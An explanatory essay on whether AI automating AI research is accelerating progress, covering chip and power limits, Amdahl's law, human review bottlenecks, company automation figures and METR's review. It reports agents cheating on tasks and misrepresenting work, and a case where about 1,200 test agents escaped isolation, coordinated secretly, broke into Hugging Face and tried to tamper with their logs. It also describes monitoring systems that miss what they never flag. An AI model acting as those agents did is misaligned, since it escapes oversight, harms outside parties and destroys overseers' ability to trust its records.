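Better chips and better software must each speed up progress in the other. If better software does nothing for chips, chip progress fades, and software progress eventually fades with it. So it matters whether AI can do the work of chip engineers, not only benefit from what they make. For larger networks, Cunningham and colleagues explain, the test is whether the largest eigenvalue of the table of effects, which measures how strongly the network amplifies its own growth, is above 1. In the example it is 0.7 plus 0.4, or 1.1.

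The network also includes money. More capable AI raises economic output, which pays for more research and more chips. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this can happen inside one company, which spends the revenue from better models on more compute, and they consider it obvious that this is already happening. In principle, the economic loop could accelerate AI even if algorithms stopped improving, because more compute and data also make models more capable.

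Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI. With software research fully automated and just 5% of the work in other sectors automated, the simulation reached a singularity within six years. They add that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if tasks are automated fast enough. But Ord's theorem requires shrinking cycles, which chip manufacture makes very unlikely, so the result is better read as a sign that growth could become very fast than as a prediction of when a singularity will happen.

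Forethought has given rough odds that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. Chip production has the highest odds even though it is the slowest loop. One plausible reason is that a second factory makes more chips without anybody having to discover anything, so it matters less if ideas are running out. The odds draw on mathematical work by Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden, who also co-wrote the 2026 paper, so that paper is not independent support for them.

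### The supply of chips, memory and electricity

The world's supply of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. At that rate it would grow 36-fold in three years, roughly the time it takes to build an advanced chip factory. New factories can't account for growth that fast, so much of it has to come from better chips and from existing factories, including some that used to make other products. Those sources will eventually run out.

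An AI chip also needs memory that can supply data quickly enough. Manufacturers stack memory chips and mount them beside the processor, in what is called high-bandwidth memory. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of it in their own factories. Nvidia's H100 chip of 2022 came with 80 gigabytes, and its B200, announced in 2024, with up to 192. Demand for this memory can therefore grow faster than the number of AI chips. If TSMC made twice as many processors, Nvidia could not sell the extra ones until the memory makers caught up.

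An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so a million of them could draw 700 megawatts before cooling, which is most of the output of a large nuclear reactor. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. If AI used a third of that, its computing power grows 3.3-fold a year, and each year's chips do 40% more work per watt, then AI's electricity use would grow about 2.4-fold a year and reach the world's entire 2024 supply in a little over six years. These assumptions are rough, but changing them moves the date by only a few years. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that power, capital or the growth of the wider economy may limit the supply of compute. Such a limit would give AI companies a stronger reason to have their artificial researchers work on chips and power stations.

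### Whether engineers were ever the main limit

In *When Machines Improve Machines*, an excerpt from a book first published in 2016, the philosopher Magnus Vinding argues that these limits make an intelligence explosion less likely than its advocates suppose. People have always used their best tools to build better ones, and those tools already do things that no human could. Human engineers are one component of a very large system, and Vinding doubts that they are the main bottleneck. If a million times as many agents began writing better software, he expects that hardware production and energy would soon hold them back. To remove those limits, they would have to advance the entire economy, which people and machines are already doing. On this view, an intelligence explosion is possible only if the whole economy can grow explosively.

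Vinding takes his main example from the software engineer Ramez Naam, who described Intel in 2010 as a self-improving superintelligence. Intel used its earlier chips to help design later ones, yet growth at Intel and other large technology companies slowed as they got bigger. This evidence is weaker than it looks because Naam mainly measured revenue, employees and servers, and a company's revenue growth can slow when it runs out of new customers. Meanwhile, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling.

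Chan and colleagues argue that the difference now may be how much of the work machines do. Intel used computers, but people did the inventing. If AI takes over a growing share of the inventing, each advance speeds up more of the process that leads to the next one. Whether AI can take over enough depends on the tasks that only people can do.

Hardware progress would still depend on fabs and power stations, as Vinding could reply, but software can improve on chips that companies have already installed. If small experiments are informative enough, software might improve a thousandfold before anyone had to build anything, and the resulting AI could then work on the economy's other bottlenecks. The involvement of the whole economy does not rule out an explosion either, because in the model by Davidson and colleagues the economy accelerates too. Vinding grants that the world economy's growth rate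 has risen sharply in the past, and doubts a repeat mainly because of recent trends in economic growth and in hardware. Those trends come from an economy in which people still did most of the research. His objection is stronger as a point about timing, since an explosion that needed new fabs and power stations would take years of construction even if machines did all the designing.

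## What human engineers and researchers still do

Software can improve without new chips, but people still take part in improving it. Suppose an AI agent proposes a new way to train a company's models. The first test gives a strange result, and a researcher works out why, because the agent can't. An engineer checks the agent's code for mistakes before the company uses it. A manager then decides whether to use a month of the company's compute on the idea, because the company wants a person to make decisions that large.

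The researcher's part ends as soon as a machine can do it. The engineer will keep checking until the company trusts another way of finding mistakes, which may happen long after machines write better code than people do. The manager will keep deciding for as long as the company wants a person to. Any of the three can hold up the whole process, so more capable machines won't necessarily remove the delay.

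### Amdahl's law

How much a delay matters follows from Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 to explain why adding processors to a computer speeds it up less than one might hope. Let h be the share of the original working time that stays at human speed, and let s be how many times as fast the rest becomes. Then:

overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

If 10% of the work stays at human speed, as in the example of the 1,000-day chip design, the whole process can go at most 10 times as fast. If only 1% does, the limit is 100 times as fast.

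| Share of work at human speed | Rest 10 times as fast | Rest 100 times as fast | Rest instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |
| 0.1% | 9.9 times | 91 times | 1,000 times |

The work that people still do matters more as the rest is automated. If people's work takes 10% of a project's time at first, it takes just over half once the rest goes 10 times as fast, and 92% once the rest goes 100 times as fast. Halving the time people need would shorten the original project by 5%, but would shorten it by 46% after the 100-fold speedup, so a company then has a much stronger reason to automate, simplify or drop that work.

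If the company keeps reducing the human share of the work, the limit on its speed-up rises. Suppose that share starts at 10% and halves every year. The highest possible speed-up is then 10 times in the first year, 20 in the second, 40 in the third and 80 in the fourth, so progress can keep accelerating. If the share stops falling at 2%, the speed-up never exceeds 50 times. Whether the human share will keep shrinking therefore matters more than its size today. Chan and colleagues say that nobody has empirical data on which tasks will remain hard to automate, or on how much those tasks would limit progress.

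The law also assumes that a project needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, meaning that the elasticity of substitution between human and machine work is zero. Companies can sometimes get around this. If an expert needs a week to pick the most promising of 100 small experiments, and compute is cheap, the company can run all 100. It can also give its agents other work while they wait for the expert. Neither method helps with a step on which everything else depends, such as settling the design of the next big training run.

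### How much of the work agents lead

Anthropic has published the most direct figures on how much research work its staff have handed over to AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the company's R&D Automation Index uses a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5, AI would have to find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution.

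Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% by August. More than 90% of the work had reached at least AL3, and none had reached AL5.

These percentages don't translate directly into speed. Suppose, for illustration, that 26% of the work now goes ten times as fast, 64% goes twice as fast and the last 10% goes no faster. By Amdahl's law, the whole goes 2.2 times as fast. If the AI-led 26% took no time, this would rise only to 2.4 times, because the work that people still direct closely would take up most of the time. Moving tasks from AL3 to AL4 would therefore help more than speeding up the tasks already at AL4.

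Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to do the rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. Any resulting bias probably affects the index's level more than its direction, since a rater that overstated AI's share by the same amount in February and August would still have found a large rise.

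A less obvious problem is that agents now do work that nobody would have done otherwise. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that reduced one class of software errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that a person would have needed four years to do it. Suppose people at a company do 100 days of work, as before, and agents add the equivalent of 35 days of long-postponed cleanup. Agents then lead 26% of the total, although people have not handed over any of their own work. If the index counts this extra work, it overstates how much of people's work agents have taken over.

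In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" by September 2026. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The word "intern" seems well chosen, because the system needs a lot of supervision. Over six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge these cases and left out those with an uncertain outcome. A one-line correction counts the same as an afternoon of help, so the figure doesn't show how much time people spent. Tasks of several days presumably need more help.

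OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work. Every category grew between January and August 2026, with large increases in coding, technical help and experiment monitoring. High-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the total. Output is a poor measure of importance, though, because a one-line decision can lead to thousands of lines of code.

People also still do some difficult work other than planning. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete, though the tasks take them hours or days. In an outside review of Anthropic, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR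 concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, although it has already helped speed up the company's progress.

Nobody outside can say exactly which contributions those are. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but that the redactions covered its analysis of the bottlenecks. McCandlish defended the redactions on the grounds that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. That may be true, but it leaves outsiders with a conclusion about human limits and little of the reasoning behind it. *When AI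 Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the wider problem that evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies.

### Checking what agents have done

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day into the company's programs as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality. However, the work of reviewing code grows with its quantity. An engineer who used to spend an hour a day reading colleagues' code would need eight hours to read eight times as much, leaving no time for other work. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck, and gives it as an example of Amdahl's law.

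The company now has an AI reviewer read every proposed change. When it tested the reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of its claude.ai website. Engineers had missed those bugs, so this is good evidence that adding an AI reviewer helps. It is much weaker evidence that AI could replace human reviewers, because the test leaves out bugs that people catch and the AI would miss.

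Two checks work best when they fail in different cases. Suppose an engineer and an AI reviewer each miss 20% of bugs. If their misses are unrelated, 4% of bugs get past both, but if they miss the same bugs, 20% do. A model reviewing code written by another copy of itself is more likely than a person to overlook the same mistakes that copy did, which is one reason to keep people in the process even when they are no better at finding bugs overall.

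AI research is also harder to check than most code, because a program can pass every test and still support a false conclusion. An agent might report that a new training method works after accidentally including the test questions in the training data. Chan and colleagues note that current systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, that recent generations have become harder to oversee, and that nobody has yet worked out how to use AI reliably for oversight. A reviewer therefore has to look for deception as well as honest mistakes.

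People already check only a tiny part of what agents do. In August 2026, according to Mint, about 30,000 agents at a time worked on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. At one second per decision, a person would need about 140 working years to check them all. An automatic monitor examined them instead and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system searched records of finished work and sent roughly 100,000 a week for further automatic review. About 50 cases a week reached a person.

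This arrangement keeps checking from slowing the agents much, and it puts people where their attention is probably most useful. But people see only the cases that the monitors flag, so if a monitor fails to detect a kind of misbehaviour altogether, none of those 50 cases will reveal it. Anthropic could estimate how much the monitors miss by having people read a random sample of the unflagged records, though this would take time.

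The three parts of the human contribution are shrinking at different rates, and checking is shrinking faster than the evidence about quality would justify. Engineers still review code because they think it matters, but companies run so many agents that they have already had to leave most other checking to machines.

### Whether judgement can be automated

Researchers often use "taste" to mean the ability to choose worthwhile problems, know which results to trust and recognise when an approach has reached a dead end. Anthropic describes it as people's main remaining advantage. If that advantage lasts, progress would still depend on how fast people can make good choices, even if the other work cost almost nothing.

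Agents do very well when somebody has already chosen the problem and defined success. In April 2026, Anthropic had a group of them work on the AI safety question of how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak model's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents, which designed every experiment themselves, closed 97% in a total of 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of compute.

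The comparison is not quite even, since two people working for a week put in perhaps 80 hours, a tenth of the agents' total. Anthropic also acknowledges that the method didn't transfer cleanly to its full-sized models, and that people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. Those rules greatly reduced the need for taste, because the score showed immediately whether an idea was any good.

Anthropic tried to measure judgement more directly. It picked 129 moments from records of its researchers' work with Claude at which the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked each what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better suggestion. Anthropic's best model of November 2025 was judged better 51% of the time, and its best model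 of April 2026 was judged better 64% of the time.

Anthropic chose moments when people had gone wrong, so these figures can't show that the models have better judgement than researchers. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models won only about 20% of the time. A model that won 64% of the first set and 20% of the second would win about 42% of an even mixture of the two. The improvement over five months is more interesting than the win rate itself, but it too concerns only the next step in a few hours of work. Deciding what a team should work on for the next year is a different kind of problem, and it takes a long time to find out whether the decision was right.

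That delay may make taste hard to learn, just as slow tests on living cells hold back learning in biology. If it takes six months to find out whether a research direction was worthwhile, a company gets two rounds of feedback a year. It could learn from records of past research instead, but those mostly cover the directions people pursued and give little idea of what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

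Anthropic offers two replies. The first is that AI progress rarely depends on brilliant ideas. New designs such as the transformer arrive years apart, and in between researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which is the kind of work Claude now does well. The second is that taste may turn out to be an ordinary capability that AI systems lack for a while and then acquire, as they did with explaining why a joke is funny. Some support for this comes from a finding, cited by Chan and colleagues, that AI systems can in some situations predict more accurately than experts which research ideas will succeed.

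Anthropic adds that progress would still speed up if Claude never acquired good taste, because choosing directions is only a single-digit percentage of the work. By Amdahl's law, if the share is 9%, the work can go at most about 11 times as fast, and if it is 1%, at most 100 times. To reach those speeds, people would have to spend all their time choosing directions, and choose 11 or 100 times as often as they do now, just as well. Anthropic has already found that its staff and their models come up with far more ideas than it can pursue.

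The AI researcher Nathan Lambert is more sceptical. He uses the phrase "lossy self-improvement" for a process in which AI helps build better AI, but the systems' growing complexity slows progress. This resembles the idea that improvements get harder to find, but here the difficulty is making each improvement work with everything already in place. A system of 10 parts has 45 pairs that might interfere with each other, and a system of 20 parts has 190, so doubling the number of parts roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

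According to OpenAI, its researchers improve a model by designing a change, writing tests for it, building the software to try it at full scale, catching errors during training and combining it with other changes. A failure at any step can hold up the whole project. If a project has ten steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, all ten succeed in about 60% of attempts. With twenty steps, this falls to 36%. As projects gain steps, AI agents would have to become more reliable just to keep the success rate constant.

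Complexity slows the loop but may not stop it from accelerating. As when ideas get harder to find, progress still speeds up if each generation's speed increases by more than the work does. Nobody has measured how much work complexity adds. AI systems may also handle complexity better than people, because they can read an entire program in minutes and keep more unfamiliar detail in mind at once.

On present evidence, computers will probably take over most of the judgement needed for work lasting hours well before they do so for work lasting months. That would considerably reduce people's share of the work and leave them with the decisions that are hardest to check and most harmful to get wrong.

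### People as a deliberate brake

Companies may not wait for machines to be as good as people before handing over those decisions. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews that Severin Field held in August and September 2025 with 25 AI researchers from companies, universities and elsewhere. Most of them expected AI to go from helping with code to doing research by itself. One professor predicted that people would then become the bottleneck and that companies "will try to remove the humans, by all means". Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The group wasn't representative, because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and many of them had a special interest in the subject. But the incentive the professor described follows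 directly from Amdahl's law.

If people leave the process, they lose the chance to notice problems and, after a while, the knowledge to fix them. Chan and colleagues warn that an AI system with goals its developers didn't intend could then pass hidden faults on to its successors. They describe a recent case in which agents escaped supervision while working on computer-security tests for OpenAI. There were about 1,200 agents, each supposedly isolated from the others. They coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also tried to tamper with the records of what they had done, which are the kind that monitors and human reviewers rely on.

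People can lose their understanding of a system while they are still formally in charge of it. A manager who has to approve 100 changes in an eight-hour day has less than five minutes for each, which is too little to understand much about them. One Anthropic employee, whom the company quotes anonymously, described days when everything breaks and they realize they no longer know what they have been doing. At OpenAI, a team stopped holding sessions to help researchers with their experiments because so few people came. Ending them saves time, but such sessions also help people learn how the systems work. To remain competent supervisors, engineers may have to keep doing some work that agents could do faster.

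Keeping people in the process delays it proportionally more as the rest of the work gets faster. Suppose a new generation of AI takes six months to build, and people then spend two weeks deciding whether to go on to the next. The decision adds about 8% to the time. If automation eventually cuts the building time to two weeks, the same decision takes up half of the total, and a rival that skips it moves twice as fast.

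A fixed review would also rule out the vertical asymptote in Ord's theorem, since no cycle could take less than two weeks. Progress could still be fast, because up to 26 generations would fit into a year. If each one doubled the efficiency of AI, the year's gain would be about 67-million-fold. To keep the pace manageable, people would also have to limit how much could change between reviews, or take longer to review bigger changes.

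People at OpenAI still set research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system, and these decisions can slow the work. After the Hugging Face attack, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August 2026, it further restricted its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, because of early evidence that it might have critical abilities in computer attacks. Over the following week, the compute going to models of that class fell by another 59% in the training work that OpenAI analysed.

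Researchers moved most of that compute to other models, whose share rose enough to make up about 85% of the drop. OpenAI's percentages imply that the total fell by only about 2%. The restriction reduced use of the model that worried the company most, and presumably gave its staff time to improve their safeguards, but it did very little to slow AI research in general. To do that, a company would have to limit total compute or decide in advance which uses of it are acceptable.

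On 6 September 2026, the day OpenAI published these figures, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in an essay that no laboratory had made its systems safe enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* that Pachocki hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards. According to *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. This would add people to the process, although most of the commercial pressure is to remove them.

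Each company has a reason to want the others to slow down first. Anthropic says it expects it would slow or pause its work if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and outsiders could verify it. It thinks such an agreement would have to include several companies in more than one country, and notes that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. One company could stop alone immediately, but Anthropic thinks this would mainly change who is in the lead.

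## Evidence on whether AI progress is speeding up

A company can hand most of its research work to AI and still improve its models at almost the same pace as before. The share of work that AI does is therefore different from uplift, which is how much faster people work with AI than without it. Both differ from acceleration, which is how much faster AI improves than it used to.

AI can write most of a company's code and still speed up its progress by only a few percent. Suppose 100 hours of a researcher's work used to include 30 hours of writing code. AI now writes 80% of that code, which used to take 24 hours, and the researcher spends 4 hours instructing it and checking the results. The same work now takes 80 hours, which is an uplift of 1.25. But research also needs compute for experiments. If labour has a third of the weight in research effort, as Ho and Whitfill assumed for OpenAI, effort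 rises by only about 8%, and algorithms improve about 8% faster. If half of the company's progress comes from better algorithms and half from larger training runs, its models improve about 4% faster.

An uplift that stays at 1.25 also raises the pace only once. As ideas get harder to find, the pace falls back towards its earlier level, so lasting acceleration requires the uplift to keep growing.

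### Uplift in trials and surveys

METR ran a randomised trial between February and June 2025 to measure directly how AI tools affect programmers' speed. Sixteen experienced open-source programmers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose for each task whether they could use AI tools. The tools made them about 20% slower, according to METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). The programmers had expected to save about a quarter of their time, and afterwards they still believed they had saved a fifth.

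The slowdown result is out of date because the tools have changed so much. The programmers' mistake about it matters more today, since most later figures for uplift come from people's own estimates.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with more programmers and newer tools, but between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI (METR, 2026). Suppose ten tasks would each take ten hours without AI, and AI saves one hour on seven of them and eight hours on the other three. AI then saves 31% of the total time, but if the programmers hold back those three tasks, the measured saving is only 10%. The trial was probably also missing the people who use AI most. METR concluded that its new estimate was probably too low and that the data were an unreliable guide to the current effect of AI tools.

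Surveys avoid this problem but depend on people judging their own productivity correctly. METR's *Featured Research* describes a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI tools in early 2026 had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2. METR sees reasons to doubt the size of this effect. METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately, and the two can differ a lot. A researcher who uses AI to draw a chart in ten minutes instead of an hour works six times as fast, but the gain in value is small if nobody would have spent an hour on the chart.

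Staff at Anthropic report much larger gains. Cunningham and colleagues cite a gain of roughly 4 times from the document Anthropic published with its Claude Mythos Preview model. By October 2026, employees using the company's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5.

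The figure of 12 comes from informal polls on Slack. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers them very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because an individual's gain is not the same as the company's. In May, METR (2026) had made similar objections to an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, including its sample size and Anthropic's framing of the questions. Even if the figure of 12 were correct, it would raise research effort only about 2.3-fold, using the opening example's weight of one third for labour, so it would not mean that AI progresses 12 times as fast.

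Another estimate starts from the eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's engineers merge. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, put that figure into several standard economic models of how coding combines with other work. In all of them, coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output.

This assumes that a line of code does as much, and is worth as much, as one written before 2025. If agents write twice as many lines to do the same job, the eightfold increase in lines is only a fourfold increase in work done. Kwa presents the conclusion as his own opinion, and some colleagues disagree with it. Claude had checked the mathematics, but no second person had. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum essay written shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos, gives a lower estimate. It puts the speed-up of research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.4 times at the start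 of 2026 and 1.6 times a few months later.

Anthropic's most dramatic figure comes from a test in which its models try to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Its best model in May 2025 made the program about 3 times as fast, and its best model in April 2026 made it about 52 times as fast. These are the company's own results, and they measure how much faster the program runs, not how much faster anyone does research.

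The starting program must have had much more room for improvement than code in daily use at a large company usually has. When AlphaEvolve improved the matrix multiplication used in training Gemini, the gain was 1%. The task is also scored automatically, which makes it unusually well suited to AI. Cunningham and colleagues note that models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on problems of this kind, but still fail most complex debugging problems. The rise from 3 to 52 is good evidence that models are rapidly getting better at one part of AI research, but this would speed up AI progress only to the extent that this part was holding up the rest.

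### The capability record

To measure acceleration, researchers need a score they can follow over several years. Most tests can't provide one, because models soon get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem by combining results from many tests, easy and hard, into one number for each model. GPT-4 (March 2023) scores about 126, GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150, and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) scores 167.

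In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score rose by around 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Its later analysis, with data up to the start of September 2026, found a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024. By this measure, progress sped up once, in 2024, and has been steady since.

AI's help with research probably did not cause the change in 2024. Chan and colleagues report that AI still wrote only a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic approved in January 2025. That share has since passed 80%, while the index has kept climbing at about the same rate. Either the help made little difference to the pace, or progress would have slowed without it.

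Epoch's index can't include models that companies keep to themselves, but METR was able to look at some of these. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff worked with Anthropic's internal data on unreleased models, training compute, the efficiency of algorithms and spending on agents, and interviewed about 15 employees. Their full report was about 100 pages long before Anthropic redacted parts of it.

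METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which the scores of the company's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

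This result depends a good deal on unreleased models. Anthropic had given a figure of 1.7 times with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models, the last of which finished training in September or October. According to thezvi, one could still argue from public models alone that there was a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate.

METR had thought a large acceleration would be surprising, because returns diminish and progress depends heavily on compute, so some other input would have to grow remarkably fast. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It estimates, with great uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, mostly by assisting people rather than working alone. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

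A 1.9-fold speed-up in the Epoch index could reflect a much larger increase in the growth of effective training compute, which counts chips and software together. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that the index rises by about 6.5 points whenever effective compute grows 2.7-fold. A rise of 14 points a year then corresponds to about ninefold yearly growth in effective compute, and a rise 1.9 times as fast to about sixtyfold. Training compute, not counting software gains, has historically grown four- or fivefold a year. If that hasn't changed, the yearly gain from software must have risen from about twofold to about thirteenfold.

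This is only a rough check, because Anthropic's version of the index may use a different scale. Still, a change that large is a reason to ask whether a point on the index means the same today as it did in 2024. METR warns that the index concentrates on tasks with easily verified answers. Companies train their models heavily on such tasks, so scores could rise faster than general usefulness. But METR also says the index has sometimes understated the growth of real-world effects.

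Another problem is that the baseline, Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow, according to METR. Suppose Anthropic used to gain 10 points a year while the best models in the industry gained 14. If it now gains 19, it is improving 1.9 times as fast as before, but only about 1.4 times as fast as the industry did. Part of the acceleration would then be Anthropic catching up with the industry. Nobody has published a comparable review of OpenAI or Google.

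### Whether METR contradicts Anthropic

In September 2026, before METR had finished its review, Anthropic reported that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of its pace of progress. Soon afterwards, newspapers reported METR's finding that the pace had doubled. The two statements are compatible because Anthropic's covered only the speed-up caused by AI, while METR's headline figure includes every cause.

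If the pace is 1.9 times what it was, and AI accounts for 80% of that 90% rise, AI alone has raised the pace by 72%, to about 1.7 times, which is short of a doubling. This is fairly close to the estimate of at least 1.5 times that, according to thezvi, Anthropic published with its Opus 5.5 model in September. It may also be too early to call the speed-up sustained, since METR's estimate is for October and includes models that had only just finished training.

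Some of the evidence agrees less well. With METR's upper figure of 2.8, the same calculation gives a speed-up from AI of about 2.4 times, so AI may already have doubled the pace. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with the internal data and found that the report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not stating its official position, took the findings to mean that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its safety policy.

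Sam McCandlish of Anthropic accepted many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research, but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". In the statement that ETV Bharat printed, he promised that Anthropic would provide its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stands relative to that policy.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report from METR's tests of public models that the abilities relevant to AI research are growing quickly and getting harder to measure, which may make it harder to tell whether progress is speeding up. A possible alternative to such tests is perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is, on average, about the next piece of a text; a lower value means better prediction. According to thezvi, in *AI #196*, OpenAI has published the record of how its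 pretraining has improved by this measure and has proposed that other companies do the same. Unlike a test score, perplexity has no point at which a model gets everything right, so it can keep showing improvement. But it covers only pretraining, and much recent progress has come from the training that follows.

### How strong the feedback is

Even a real doubling in the pace of AI progress would not show whether AI can keep speeding itself up. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without further growth in the number of researchers or the supply of chips. To work out whether the current feedback loop is strong enough for that, they calculate how much further improvement a one-point gain on the Epoch index would produce.

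A better model makes research more productive by some percentage, x. More productive research improves the algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both been tripling each year, so a rise of x in one eventually brings a rise of x in the other. (This amounts to an r of 1.) More efficient algorithms then raise the index, by about 6.5 points for every 2.7-fold improvement. The loop sustains itself if the point that went in brings at least one new point out:

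1 × x × 6.5 > 1

For the acceleration to sustain itself, each additional point on the index must make AI research more than about 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate, from engineers' reports of their own productivity gains, that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. They conclude that the acceleration is not yet self-sustaining, though the feedback seems to be getting stronger.

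With 9%, one point of improvement leads to about 0.6 of a further point. This ratio is like Yudkowsky's k for a nuclear reactor, and at 0.6 the reaction dies out without outside input. But companies keep adding chips and staff. If every round returns 0.6 of the one before, a point of progress from outside the loop eventually becomes 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 and so on, or about 2.5 points. A loop that can't sustain itself could therefore still more than double the pace, given enough time, so METR's finding and the negative result of Cunningham and colleagues can both be right.

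However, this result is sensitive to its inputs, and the table shows how far the 15% threshold moves if one of them changes. The faster rates of algorithmic progress come from other estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, while the faster growth in research effort is hypothetical.

| Assumption | Gain in research productivity needed per point | Is 9% enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms and research effort both triple each year | 15% | No |
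| Algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year | 13% | No |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year | 7% | Yes |
| Research effort grows fivefold a year | 23% | No |

The tenfold estimate covers improvements to every stage of development, while the threefold one covers only pretraining. Since coding agents benefit from every stage, the tenfold estimate is arguably the right one to use, and it would mean the loop already sustains itself. Research effort may also have grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. The share must have been below 1% at the start, so this growth may not have added much to total effort until recently, but it will matter more if it continues.

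The 9% figure is no more reliable. It depends on the kind of self-report that, in METR's first trial, was wrong even about whether AI sped work up or slowed it down. It also treats engineers' productivity as the productivity of research as a whole. If salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing models, as one estimate suggests, a 9% gain in engineers' output might raise total research effort by only 3%, and the loop would have to be five times as strong.

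Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, uses the model by Cunningham and colleagues and is similarly pessimistic, estimating that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If the threshold is 15%, each point on the index now makes research only 1.5% to 3% more productive. He expects very fast progress by the standards of almost any other technology, but no sudden explosion soon.

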